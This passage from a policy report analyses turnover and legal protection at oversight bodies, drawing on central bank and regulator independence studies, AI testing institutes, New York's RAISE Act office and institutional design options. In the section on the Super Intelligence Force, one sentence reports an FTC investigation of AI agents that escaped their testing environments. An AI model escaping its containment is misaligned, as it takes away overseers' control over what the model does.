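The other change, an order of April 2025, could affect a young body more. Under the order, a new employee's job ends with the probationary period unless the agency certifies that keeping the person serves the public interest. Previously, new employees became permanent unless the agency dismissed them. An institute in its second year could now lose much of its staff if officials do not complete the certifications.

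Even the old protections did not stop agencies from moving senior executives to unwelcome posts, and they did not help employees who resigned after a transfer to another city. Researchers do not yet have enough data to measure how the new rules have affected departure rates.

### The case for some turnover

Some turnover is useful because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who left an AI company for a testing institute in 2023 may never have worked with the methods used to train the models of 2026. New arrivals bring that knowledge, and former officials who join companies can explain to their new employers what the regulator requires. However, an official who hopes for a job at a company may treat it leniently.

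By the retention formula, a body that replaces everyone who leaves will have roughly 19% of its staff with less than two years' service if annual turnover is 10%, and 51% if it is 30%. Turnover of 30% might suit a team that designs tests for new models and can hand over its work as code, but it would suit inspectors or rule-writers badly, because they need to remember what a company promised three years ago.

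Turnover brings in current knowledge only if the body is hiring. GAO counted about 127,000 new employees across the US government in 2025, or one for every three who left.

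## Measuring turnover and the effect of legal protection

Most of the bodies described so far attracted attention because they had lost a leader, so they are a poor sample for judging whether legal protection works. Researchers have instead counted leadership changes at many institutions and compared the counts with the legal protection each leader had. They began with central banks, whose results are easy to measure because countries publish inflation rates.

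### Counting central bank governors

Early studies of central bank independence scored banks on their statutes. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, argued that statutes leave many disputes unsettled and that governments do not always follow them. Argentine law, for example, gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors stayed in office for about 13 months on average.

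The study therefore added a measure of practice, the turnover rate: the number of changes of governor divided by the number of years observed. A rate of 0.25 means one change every four years. Argentina had the highest rate, 0.93, and Iceland the lowest, 0.03.

Cukierman and colleagues gave two reasons for treating high turnover among central bank governors as a sign of low independence. A government that often gets to choose a governor can pick obedient ones, and it may be getting rid of those who resist. A governor who expects to leave before the next election also has little reason to start a policy that takes longer than that. Since most governments face elections at least four years apart, they expected independence to fall seriously once turnover passed a threshold between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year. They did not treat low turnover as proof of independence, because a compliant governor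 may stay for decades.

In data on up to 72 countries over four decades, the law was a poor guide to how long governors stayed in office. Governors with longer legal terms did stay longer, but the length of the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

In developing countries, higher turnover was associated with higher inflation, but a central bank's score for legal independence made no detectable difference. The study estimated that a developing country with 11% inflation and a turnover rate of 0.2 would have had about 23% inflation if its turnover rate had been 0.5. In industrial countries, where no central bank's turnover rate exceeded 0.2 over the whole period, turnover explained little of the variation in inflation, but countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation.

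Even there, the useful part of the law was its limits on lending to the government. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal made no significant contribution. This counts against the view that secure tenure is the core of independence. It fits the history of the US consumer bureau, where the duties Congress wrote into the statute outlasted the director's protection from dismissal.

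### When bad results cause turnover

High turnover might accompany inflation because governments dismiss central bank governors who let prices rise. To check for this reverse causation, Cukierman and colleagues tested whether turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and whether inflation predicted later turnover. They found both patterns, which they described as a vicious circle.

Dreher, Sturm and de Haan (2008), in *Does high inflation cause central bankers to lose their job?*, cast more doubt on turnover as a measure of central bank independence. The 2007 working-paper version used the terms of governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 to estimate the chance that a governor would be replaced in a given year. Inflation raised that chance, as did elections, political instability and the share of the term already served. Once they allowed for inflation's effect on turnover,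 turnover was no longer significantly related to inflation, and they called it a poor indicator of independence. This does not prove that turnover is harmless, since corrections of this kind often make estimates much less precise.

The link also depends heavily on a few extreme cases. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) found that in many comparisons turnover did not matter after controlling for other factors, and that it mattered in the rest only after high-inflation countries were added to the sample.

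Turnover rates can also obscure why regulators leave. William Webster's exit from the US audit board had nothing to do with the board's policies, but it would raise the board's turnover rate as much as the dismissal of a regulator who had annoyed a president.

Researchers can partly avoid reverse causation by studying an unexpected departure. Jens Weidmann, president of Germany's Bundesbank and a critic of the European Central Bank's asset purchases, announced his resignation without warning in 2021. A working paper by Grebe and Tillmann, summarised by IMFS (2026), a Frankfurt research institute, found that the news made survey respondents much less certain about future inflation. One departure can evidently change outsiders' expectations, even when the person leaving has only one vote on a large council. However, the finding is about expectations, and a central bank's policy might not change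 at all.

### Scoring the independence of regulators

Political scientists adapted these methods to regulators. The best-known measure is Fabrizio Gilardi's index of formal independence, which scores an agency's statute from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to five subjects: the status of the head, the status of the board, relations with government and parliament, control of money and staff, and regulatory powers. An agency scores higher if, for instance, its head serves a long, non-renewable term and the government cannot dismiss the head over policy.

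*The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) used the index to study why governments in 17 European countries gave some agencies more independence than others. Governments may do so because investors will not trust their promises unless somebody else carries them out, or because they fear losing power and want to stop their successors from undoing their policies. Either motive would make a simple comparison of protected and unprotected agencies misleading, because the protected ones would be those whose founders expected the most interference. Even if the heads of protected agencies leave as often as the heads of unprotected ones, the law may still have prevented several dismissals.

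Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, examined 175 agencies and objected to how indices like this one choose and combine their items. In their later work they dropped four items, including who appoints the head, because these did not fit with the rest. A rule on whether the head may hold another public office distinguished independent agencies from dependent ones much better than the rule on dismissal did. A for-cause clause may therefore be a weaker guide to a statute as a whole than lawyers tend to assume.

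### Does formal independence keep heads in office?

In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) compared these legal scores with the careers of 321 heads of 87 Western European agencies. They measured de facto independence by combining the turnover rate with the share of changes of government that were followed by a new agency head within six months. The average agency had a turnover rate of 0.19, or about one change every five years, and 9% of changes of government were followed by a new head within six months.

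Agencies with more formal independence also had more de facto independence, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in the legal score raised de facto independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In terms of turnover alone, this implies that the average head would stay about eight months longer. The strength of a country's rule of law had roughly twice the effect. However, founders can rewrite a statute but can do very little about how far a country's politicians respect the law.

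The result is also fragile. Before adjustment for differences between countries, the correlation between formal and de facto independence was close to zero (0.03). The link appeared only after Hanretty and Koop adjusted for the rule of law and for how many parties or institutions must agree before a government can act. This suggests that strong legal protection was more common where other restraints on politicians were weak, as Gilardi's credibility argument would predict. When Hanretty and Koop looked for a new head within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect of formal independence narrowly missed being statistically significant, even by a lenient threshold.

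Their examples help explain why the effect is small. Clear dismissals were rare. Far more often, a government declined to reappoint a head whose term had ended, as the British Treasury did with Martin Wheatley. In Portugal, the competition authority's chair lost his post this way after quarrelling with ministers over his treatment of formerly state-owned utilities. A single non-renewable term would at least remove the temptation to please ministers to be reappointed.

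Legal protection seems to matter more for agency heads with ties to an opposition party. In *Credibility vs. Control*, Ennser-Jedenastik followed about 300 heads of 100 agencies in 16 countries between 2000 and 2013 and estimated their risk of leaving early. Opposition-linked heads had a 54% higher risk at any given time than non-partisan heads. This average difference largely disappeared after adjustment for other factors, because it varied widely with legal protection and time in office. At an agency with average protection, an opposition-linked head had 3.8 times the risk of a non-partisan one after a year in office, and 1.7 times after three years. At well-protected agencies, opposition-linked heads generally had no higher risk.

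These figures are based on few people. By the third year, only 15 opposition-linked heads served at agencies where the study could detect the penalty, and by the fourth only five. The study also counted most resignations as removals, so a head who left for a better-paid job could be counted as a political removal.

One of its findings conflicts with the usual case for protection. Heads of more independent agencies were more likely to leave during roughly their first three years, and became significantly less likely to leave only after six and a half years. Ennser-Jedenastik suggests that these agencies get more scrutiny early on. Many heads would finish a four- or five-year term before they benefited.

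Governments also respond to legal protection by choosing party allies more often. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, studied 684 appointments of heads, deputies and board members. The estimated chance that an appointee had ties to a governing party rose from 3% at agencies with the least formal independence to between 26% and 28% at those with the most. The pattern held after adjustment for differences between countries, which was needed because countries where parties fill many public jobs might also give agencies more formal independence to reassure investors. The study could identify only party ties on the public record, so it probably missed some allies.

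The two results are consistent because protection makes it harder to remove an opponent and also makes the post more valuable to a government that can fill it with an ally.

The effect of independence on the quality of an agency's work is harder to measure. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compared competition authorities in 30 mostly rich countries and found that those with more formal independence did better work. It found no such benefit from formal accountability to politicians. Countries that protect their regulators may also pay and staff them better, so legal protection probably does not explain all of the difference.

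### Vacancies and performance

A turnover rate can make an agency look stable even when its top post is vacant. During President Trump's first term, the Department of Veterans Affairs had four secretaries, counting acting ones, but the post was vacant for only about four months. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had one leader for the whole term but never a Senate-confirmed one, so its turnover rate would be lower.

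*Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?* (Piper and Lewis 2022) combines records of vacancies during one administration with a 2020 survey in which federal executives rated their own agencies. Agencies without a confirmed leader for three or four years scored about one standard deviation lower than agencies with consistent confirmed leadership. That gap is large, but executives may blame a missing boss for problems with other causes, and a president may be slow to fill posts at agencies that are already struggling. Piper and Lewis looked for signs of this reverse causation, but a survey taken at one time cannot rule it out.

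*Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance* (Richardson, Piper and Lewis, 2025) addresses the problem of self-rating by using ratings from executives who work closely with an agency. Vacancies were still associated with lower ratings, even after accounting for disagreements between Republicans and Democrats about what good performance is.

Their explanation is that temporary leaders avoid slow projects. In 2021 the US personnel office was still processing federal retirement claims by hand in a disused limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Automating the work would have required years and the cooperation of hundreds of agencies. An acting director who expected to leave within months had little reason to start, and staff had little reason to commit to a project the next director might cancel. An AI testing institute with temporary leaders would have similar trouble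 building secure laboratories or negotiating lasting access to companies' models.

An experienced career official can sometimes run an agency better than a political appointee. The studies are less useful for predicting what happens when a president installs an acting head to change an agency's direction, as President Trump did twice at the consumer bureau.

### Turnover at three young bodies

The table shows the turnover rate for the US AI institute, the UK AI institute and California's privacy agency. The rate counts each permanent director who had left by early December 2026 and excludes interim directors, as some central bank studies do. The observation period starts when the first director took office or, for the UK institute, when the government launched it. Several dates for the two AI institutes come from press reports and may be off by a few weeks, which would barely change the results.

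| Body | Observed from | Months observed | Permanent directors who left | Changes a year | Under another rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI institute | February 2024 | 34 | Kelly, Burns, Fall | 1.06 | 0.71 without Burns |
| UK AI institute | November 2023 | 37 | Ilott | 0.32 | 0.65 with Beaumont, the interim director |
| California Privacy Protection Agency | October 2021 | 62 | Soltani | 0.19 | 0.39 once Kemp leaves |

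With so few events, whether one person is counted can change a turnover rate more than any difference in law would. The US rate is more than four times the threshold for central banks, but about a third of it comes from counting Collin Burns, who may never have formally started. The UK rate doubles if interim directors are counted. California's rate matches the average for European regulators and will double when Tom Kemp leaves.

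Ignoring interim directors also hides a large difference in how long the bodies went without a permanent director. The US institute appears to have spent about 18 of its 34 months without one, compared with roughly 11 of 37 for the British institute and 3 of 62 for the Californian agency. The vacancy studies suggest that this difference may matter more than the number of exits.

### What three exits can prove

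The US figure is uncertain because it is based on only three exits in 2.83 years. If directors leave at random at a constant underlying rate (a Poisson process), a rough 95% interval for that rate is 0.2 to 3.1 changes a year. At the lower limit, about 0.6 exits would be expected over the period, and the chance of three or more would be 2.5%. At the upper limit, about 8.8 would be expected, and the chance of three or fewer would be 2.5%.

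At the highest turnover rate in that range, directors would last about four months on average. At the lowest, they would last more than four and a half years, which is normal for a regulator.

If the true rate were 0.2, three or more exits in 34 months would happen about once in 50 such periods. This is weaker evidence of an unstable post than it would otherwise be, because the US institute was included in this comparison partly for its frequent changes of director. Among 50 ordinary agencies, we would expect about one to have a run like this. If Burns does not count, the chance of at least two exits is about one in nine, which is unremarkable.

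The contrast with Britain is even weaker. Three of the four permanent directors who left the two institutes were from the US institute. If both institutes had the same underlying turnover rate, the chance of the US institute having at least three of the four departures would be more than one in four.

Even these calculations overstate what the data show, because they treat each exit as independent. Burns and Chris Fall left within about three months of each other, under the same commerce secretary and White House. The reported reasons for Burns's removal are much better evidence of political control than the number of exits.

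### When stability is misleading

A count of departures cannot capture what the European Court of Justice called "prior compliance". If an agency head drops an investigation before a minister complains, the head keeps the job and the agency looks independent by this measure.

Hanretty and Koop had to assume that long tenure was not a sign of deference. To test this, they looked at the 26 heads who had served for at least 12 years. Eighteen had worked at agencies where the head never changed soon after a new government took office, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest obedience. Valfrid Paulsson, who ran Sweden's environment agency, successfully opposed his own government's plan to dam a river. The check is reassuring about these few long-serving heads but less so about the rest, since someone willing to please any government could also survive several elections.

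Long tenure can also mean that the head is lenient with the regulated industry. Companies have little reason to lobby against a lenient head, and their support may even help that head resist ministers. Hanretty and Koop measured only independence from politicians, but they mention an argument that an agency's dependence on industry can strengthen its independence from government. In their data, heads lasted longer in countries where business and government coordinate closely, although the combined measure of independence showed no such effect. Those heads may have lasted because they did their jobs well or because they suited industry.

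*Slaughter* could eventually allow a better test of what protection does. Researchers could compare US boards that lost a for-cause clause in June 2026 with boards that never had one, before and after the ruling. The comparison will be messy because the President had emptied many of the protected seats before the Court ruled. Researchers would also need to track enforcement cases and rules, since members who know they can be removed at any time may stay in office by giving the President no reason to remove them.

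## Design choices for AI oversight bodies

Three days after *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service listed what Congress can still do to limit a president's control of an agency. Congress can take back the agency's powers, divide them among other agencies or abolish the agency. It can also require the Senate to confirm more of the agency's officials and set procedures, such as quorum and supermajority rules, that the agency must follow before it acts. These options can reduce what a president gains from dismissing an official, though they do not keep anyone in office.

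Congress would struggle to take powers back from an existing agency, because the President could veto the attempt. The founders of a new AI body can avoid this problem by giving its strongest powers an expiry date. If a licensing power lapses after five years, a president who wants to keep it needs a majority in both houses, and opponents don't need the two-thirds majorities required to override a veto. But useful powers can also lapse by accident. A 2015 law that protected companies from lawsuits for sharing information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025 during a budget dispute, although both parties broadly supported the law.

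### A statute that lists duties

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, or use one to change what agencies do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" across the government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the US AI institute got its third name at about the same time. A statute can fix a body's name and mission, but the list of duties it gives the body matters more. The judge who stopped the layoffs at the consumer bureau relied on such a list. A law that only established an AI testing centre would require the government to keep it open but not to test anything.

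Statutes can take years to pass, and their wording goes out of date. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the New York State Senate's text. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the Act won't cover those models until the legislature amends it. A legislature could let the oversight body adjust such a threshold, but a later head could then raise it until the law covered almost no developers.

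The RAISE Act also directly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, whoever runs the state's AI office. In California, by contrast, the privacy agency wrote the rules on automated decisions, and its board cut them back before adoption. A duty written into the statute does not go through agency drafting, where it could be weakened. *Slaughter* does not restrict either kind of duty.

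### Quorums, supermajorities and staggered terms

A supermajority rule is meant to stop a president's appointees from changing policy alone. Suppose a board has five seats, no party may hold more than three, and every decision needs four votes. The majority then needs at least one member of the other party. But if the president dismisses the two minority members, the remaining three cannot reach four votes and the board can decide nothing. If Congress instead required the votes of four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three could change policy alone if they all agreed.

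A better version would count all five seats only for decisions to repeal a safety rule. A simple majority could still write rules, bring cases and publish findings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable procedural rules for agencies. But a rule that makes only repeals harder is less neutral, and a president could argue that it locks in a predecessor's policy.

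Quorum rules also give the Senate some control, since it can keep a board from acting by refusing to confirm members. How long a board goes without a quorum may depend on who is harmed by the lapse. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission lost its quorum in February 2017, which held up approvals for gas pipelines. The industry pressed for new members, and the commission had a quorum again by August. The Merit Systems Protection Board went without a quorum for five years, which mainly hurt dismissed federal employees. An AI commission would probably regain its quorum quickly if developers needed its permission before a release. If they could release anything the commission had not forbidden, they would have little reason to press for new members.

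Staggered terms remain lawful, but at federal agencies they no longer prevent a president from replacing a whole board. They still keep members' terms from all expiring in the same month and make an early dismissal conspicuous, but they require the Senate to confirm someone nearly every year. Staggering is more useful in states, where the law may still protect members from dismissal.

### Successors and dismissals

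A statute can name a successor to keep a body running when its head leaves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's succession clause, which named the deputy director, failed in 2017 because a judge held that the President could still choose someone else under the Vacancies Act. Congress could fix this by stating that the deputy's succession is exclusive and that the Act does not apply. That is probably lawful, but the President could also dismiss a politically appointed deputy, so a career official with civil service protection would be a safer choice.

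New York limits who can become acting head of its financial regulator. When the post is vacant, the governor may designate one of the existing deputies, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 202. Superintendent* (2014). A similar rule would have made it harder for the White House to bring in an outsider overnight, as it did with Mick Mulvaney. But a deputy may continue a failing policy out of loyalty to the person who chose it.

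If the director of a testing institute required Senate confirmation, the Vacancies Act would limit how long an acting head could serve. That limit does not apply to the US AI institute now. But confirmation would mean a presidential appointment, and the precedents that let Congress restrict dismissals are strongest for officials appointed by a department head. Confirmation would also be slow, as CISA's long wait for a director shows. For a small institute, it seems better to have the Secretary appoint the director and to allow dismissal only for cause.

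A requirement to give written reasons is weaker than a for-cause clause, because it allows removal for any reason. Congress has imposed this requirement for inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies. A president must send Congress detailed, case-specific reasons 30 days before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but refused to reinstate anyone, because the President could give notice and remove them again a month later.

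A requirement to give written reasons 30 days before a dismissal would have made the Commerce Department state on the record why it dropped Collin Burns from the AI institute in April 2026, though it would not have kept him there. Later candidates would have known whether having worked for Anthropic disqualified them. Written reasons take little effort, but officials may keep them bland, and a published accusation can harm someone unfairly. A president might challenge the 30-day wait as a limit on the removal power. Congress could avoid that argument by asking for the reasons within a week after the dismissal.

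### A duty to publish

A legal duty to publish makes it harder for an oversight body to change direction without outsiders noticing. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why the US AI institute had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing. No law required the institute to resume releasing them.

New York's law creates a narrow reporting duty. From January 2028, the state's AI office must report each year on safety incidents, but only in anonymised, aggregated form. The individual incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The distribution list is the better part of the design. The minority leaders of both chambers receive the report along with the governor and the majority, so an administration cannot easily keep it from the opposition.

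A testing institute needs a different rule, such as a duty to announce every completed test of a released model and publish a summary within 90 days of the release. The director could withhold dangerous details but would have to send a signed explanation to the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees. The main risk is that companies may refuse to hand over unreleased models if they expect the results to become public. Limiting the duty to released models would reduce that risk.

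The law should also entitle the public, not just Congress, to the information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998) the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue over information that a statute entitled them to see. Presidents have objected to laws that make officials send Congress reports or recommendations without White House review, and *Slaughter* may encourage more such objections. A duty to publish test results is easier to defend than a duty to give Congress independent policy advice.

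### Money and pay

Multi-year funding protects a body from losing its budget in one bad year. It also helps against a newer tactic, in which a president withholds money until it expires. In August 2025, President Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the budget year that much of the money would expire before Congress had to answer, and the Supreme Court let him keep about $4 billion frozen. This is much harder to do with money that stays available for three years. However, multi-year funding also gives legislators less leverage over a body that is performing badly.

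The RAISE Act funds its office with a levy on large developers, who pay proportionate shares of the cost of administering the Act, including indirect costs. New York's legislature still has to authorise the spending, but cutting the office would save taxpayers little. The law should also set the amount by formula, so that an acting head cannot decline to request the money, as one did at the consumer bureau.

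Special pay scales slow the loss of specialists to industry. Congress can create them freely, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and the consumer bureau already pay more than ordinary agencies. They need careful management. In 2025 the Homeland Security inspector general found that CISA had given bonuses meant for cybersecurity specialists to staff in other jobs. Higher pay does not protect employees from dismissal, and it may not keep those who object to a new mission.

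### Inside a department

A body inside a department can start quickly and share the department's buildings, lawyers and security clearances. It can also work with intelligence agencies more easily than an outside body could. But the department's head can redirect it without anyone else's approval, as happened with the US AI institute.

The House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 to write the institute into law, but Congress has not enacted it. In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill with the same aim, the Future of AI Innovation Act, and the House Science Committee approved another, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, but both lapsed when that Congress ended. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

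A bill that only established the institute in law would have changed little in 2025 and 2026, because neither administration closed it. The bill would also have needed a list of required tests and a duty to publish for the renaming and the pause in reporting to matter less. Congress also still sets the budget every year, and an institute with $10 million would be small even if the law made it permanent.

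### New York's AI office

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and concerns risks such as a model helping someone kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. An office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the regulator Benjamin Lawsky once led, will administer the act. The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

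DIGIT's head has no tenure. The Act requires the office to report to the superintendent of financial services but sets no term or qualifications for its head. Under the general law on the department, the superintendent appoints the head of each unit, who serves at the superintendent's pleasure unless civil service law provides otherwise, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Financial Services Law*. The governor appoints the superintendent with the state senate's consent and can dismiss the superintendent at will. A governor could therefore change DIGIT's head by persuading or replacing one official, the superintendent.

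The office's first full-time employee was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, who had been head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company. Governor Kathy Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September 2026, three months before the law was due to take effect. The office apparently had no full-time director at that point. It opened registration for large developers on 10 November.

DIGIT shares enforcement of the RAISE Act with the attorney general. The office can write regulations and, after a hearing, fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in it, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The attorney general must sue to impose the larger penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New Yorkers elect the attorney general separately,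 so the governor cannot dismiss that official. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit led by Cristy Phillips to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

This division is probably the Act's best protection against a change of leadership, but the attorney general still depends on DIGIT for incident reports. Companies send the reports to DIGIT, which must consider passing them to the attorney general but does not have to. A passive head of DIGIT could therefore leave the attorney general without the evidence for a case. James's whistleblower portal is another source of evidence, but it is less reliable than mandatory reports. The legislature could remove this dependence on DIGIT by requiring companies to send each report to both offices.

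The department's history suggests that an appointment can be a poor guide to how it will regulate. When Governor Andrew Cuomo nominated Maria Vullo, a longtime corporate lawyer, to succeed Lawsky in January 2016, Carrier Management (2016) reported that the choice signalled a shift in the state's oversight of Wall Street. A year later, Vullo's department fined Deutsche Bank $425 million and adopted a strict cybersecurity regulation for financial firms. The National Law Review now cites that regulation as a reason for AI developers to expect close examination from DIGIT.

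A state body is also vulnerable to federal action. Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, but Congress can override one and a court might strike one down. In either case, DIGIT could lose most of its work even if it kept its staff and leaders.

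### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress can place a body outside the President's control by making it part of the legislature. It did so in 1972 with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which studied the likely effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the two parties, governed the office. They chose its director for a six-year term and could remove the director, both without the President's involvement.

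The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) produced about 750 studies, on subjects from missile defence to genetic testing. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending ended the office's funding of about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its reports often arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform and that other bodies could do the work. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative, won a House vote to preserve some of the funding, but the final budget included money only to close the office. Congress never repealed the OTA's statute, so the office still exists in law but has no staff.

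The balanced board protected the OTA's studies from partisan control, but it gave few legislators a reason to fight for the office. The office's main clients were committee chairs, and Democrats had held the House for 40 years, so most of the Republicans who took over in 1995 had never been able to commission a study. An AI office in Congress might be safer if any member, or at least the senior minority member of each committee, could request studies from it.

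An AI oversight body might be safer inside the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, which survived deep cuts in the 1990s. GAO already carries out technology assessments, and a small AI unit there would have no separate budget line for opponents to delete. The President appoints GAO's head with the Senate's consent, but only Congress can remove that person during a 15-year term. The unit could study models and publish findings, but it could not license or fine anyone, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. It would also depend on companies' cooperation or congressional subpoenas for access.

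### The Super Intelligence Force and an industry body

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it. The force answers to Trump and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. It had no statutory authority, budget or place in government, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

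The White House said in November that Trump had formally established the Force, but a president cannot give a body statutory powers by announcing it. Its members have only the authority of their existing posts, which is considerable and extends to the intelligence agencies, Pentagon research and federal hiring. This arrangement also creates an awkward overlap, because Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments while the Force coordinates the government's relations with the same companies. The next president could abolish the Force with another announcement.

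Five days before that announcement, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. The accord contains no penalties or deadlines. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor them, according to ABC News.

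*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed an industry body in July. Companies can form an association, inspect one another and expel members who break its standards without a president's permission, but they would need a statute to bind companies that refuse to join, as Microsoft and Amazon might.

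The closest American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and must generally join. It writes rules and fines its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must approve most of its rules. The SEC can remove FINRA's officers only after a hearing and for serious failings, such as wilfully breaking the law. FINRA's leaders therefore have stronger legal protection than the SEC's commissioners, whom the President can probably now dismiss at will.

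Making an AI oversight body private would only partly protect it from presidential influence. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably cannot make the final decision when it uses government power. An AI body with binding rules would also need a public supervisor, and a president who controlled that supervisor could use it to influence the body. The SEC's chair has similar influence over the PCAOB, the audit regulator.

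Industry bodies have a mixed record. Auditors largely regulated themselves until the Enron scandal. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, has a better reputation. Its experts inspect plants and rate them, and an insurer that the utilities own has used the ratings in setting premiums. Each utility knows that one accident could turn the public against all of them. AI companies share that worry, but they compete much harder than nuclear utilities did. The nuclear institute also has the backing of a public regulator that can shut plants. The institute keeps its ratings confidential, which helps managers speak frankly, but doing the same for AI would leave the public with little information.

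### A testing institute under two designs

A hypothetical institute has 60 staff and runs ten kinds of test for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. A new government wants less attention to safety, and the founding director leaves. Each employee then has a 30% chance of leaving too, so the institute should expect to lose 18 people.

Under the weak design, the institute exists by ministerial order and receives funding one year at a time. It pays ordinary civil service salaries, has no duty to publish, and has two people who can run each test. Under the strong design, a statute lists the ten tests and requires publication. The institute has three years of funding, special pay, a named successor, an exemption from general hiring freezes, and three people trained to run each test.

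With two people per test, the chance that both leave is 0.3², or 9%. The chance that at least one of the ten tests has nobody left to run it is 1 − 0.91¹⁰, or 61%. With three people per test, these chances fall to 2.7% and 24%.

The two designs also recover at different speeds. If the weak institute cannot hire for a year and then fills its 18 empty posts evenly over the next year, it has 1,116 of a possible 1,440 staff-months available over the two years. If the strong institute starts hiring after three months and finishes nine months later, it has 1,305.

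| | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| Who replaces the founder at first | Anyone the minister chooses | The deputy |
| Chance that at least one test has no trained staff | 61% | 24% |
| Staff time available over two years | 78% | 91% |
| What the government needs to drop a kind of test | A memo | A new law |
| What the public learns if a result is unwelcome | Possibly nothing | A summary, or notice that the director withheld it |

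The gap in staff time is smaller than one might expect. The strong institute still has about a one-in-four chance of losing a test. The larger difference is in what the government can do without giving reasons. Even so, a minister who dislikes the strong institute can eventually appoint a director who runs all ten tests badly, and can cut its budget when the three years end.

The calculation assumes that people leave independently. If all three people trained for a test joined last year and the government dismisses recent hires, the institute loses all three, and having trained the third adds no protection. The institute should therefore include at least one long-serving employee in the group trained for each test.

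The strong design also takes staff time and money to maintain. If ten employees each spend a day a week learning a third role, the institute loses the equivalent of two full-time staff. An annual supplement of $50,000 each for 40 specialists costs $2 million, a fifth of the US AI institute's regular budget. Training the third person needs no legislation, so a director with a weak statute and little money could start with that.

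### Can a body be too durable?

Rules that make an oversight body hard to redirect also make its mistakes harder to correct. A statute that lists specific dangers might keep an institute testing for one that has faded. A deputy who takes over automatically may share the founder's mistakes. At-will removal, by contrast, makes it easier to replace a regulator whom critics consider too lenient, as the SEC did at the PCAOB in 2021.

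The best reply is to protect how the body works and leave its conclusions open to revision. A duty to publish gives outside researchers the material to find an institute's errors without committing the institute to any view of AI. Lists of required tests need regular review. New York's office must include any recommended changes to the RAISE Act in its annual report, so legislators receive them every year, though they may ignore them.

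Industry influence is harder to guard against. AI companies supply the models and many of the experts, and under a levy they also supply the money. A long-lasting body gives them more time to build friendly relations with its staff. ABC News reported that OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the US AI institute more money and support. This could reflect concern about safety or a preference for a tester that cannot give it orders. A levy set by formula gives the companies less bargaining power. Barring staff from joining a company soon after testing its models would also help, but it would deter some of the specialists the institute most needs.

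Supermajority requirements carry the greatest risk of this kind, because a company that wants no new rules has to win over only enough members to block them. At a young body with few rules in force, a deadlock leaves the industry largely unregulated. A new AI commission should therefore adopt its first rules by simple majority and require a supermajority only to repeal them. Critics can fairly object that this would also protect bad rules. Letting each rule expire after five years unless a simple majority renews it would answer much of that objection, and by then the commission would have some evidence of whether the rule worked.
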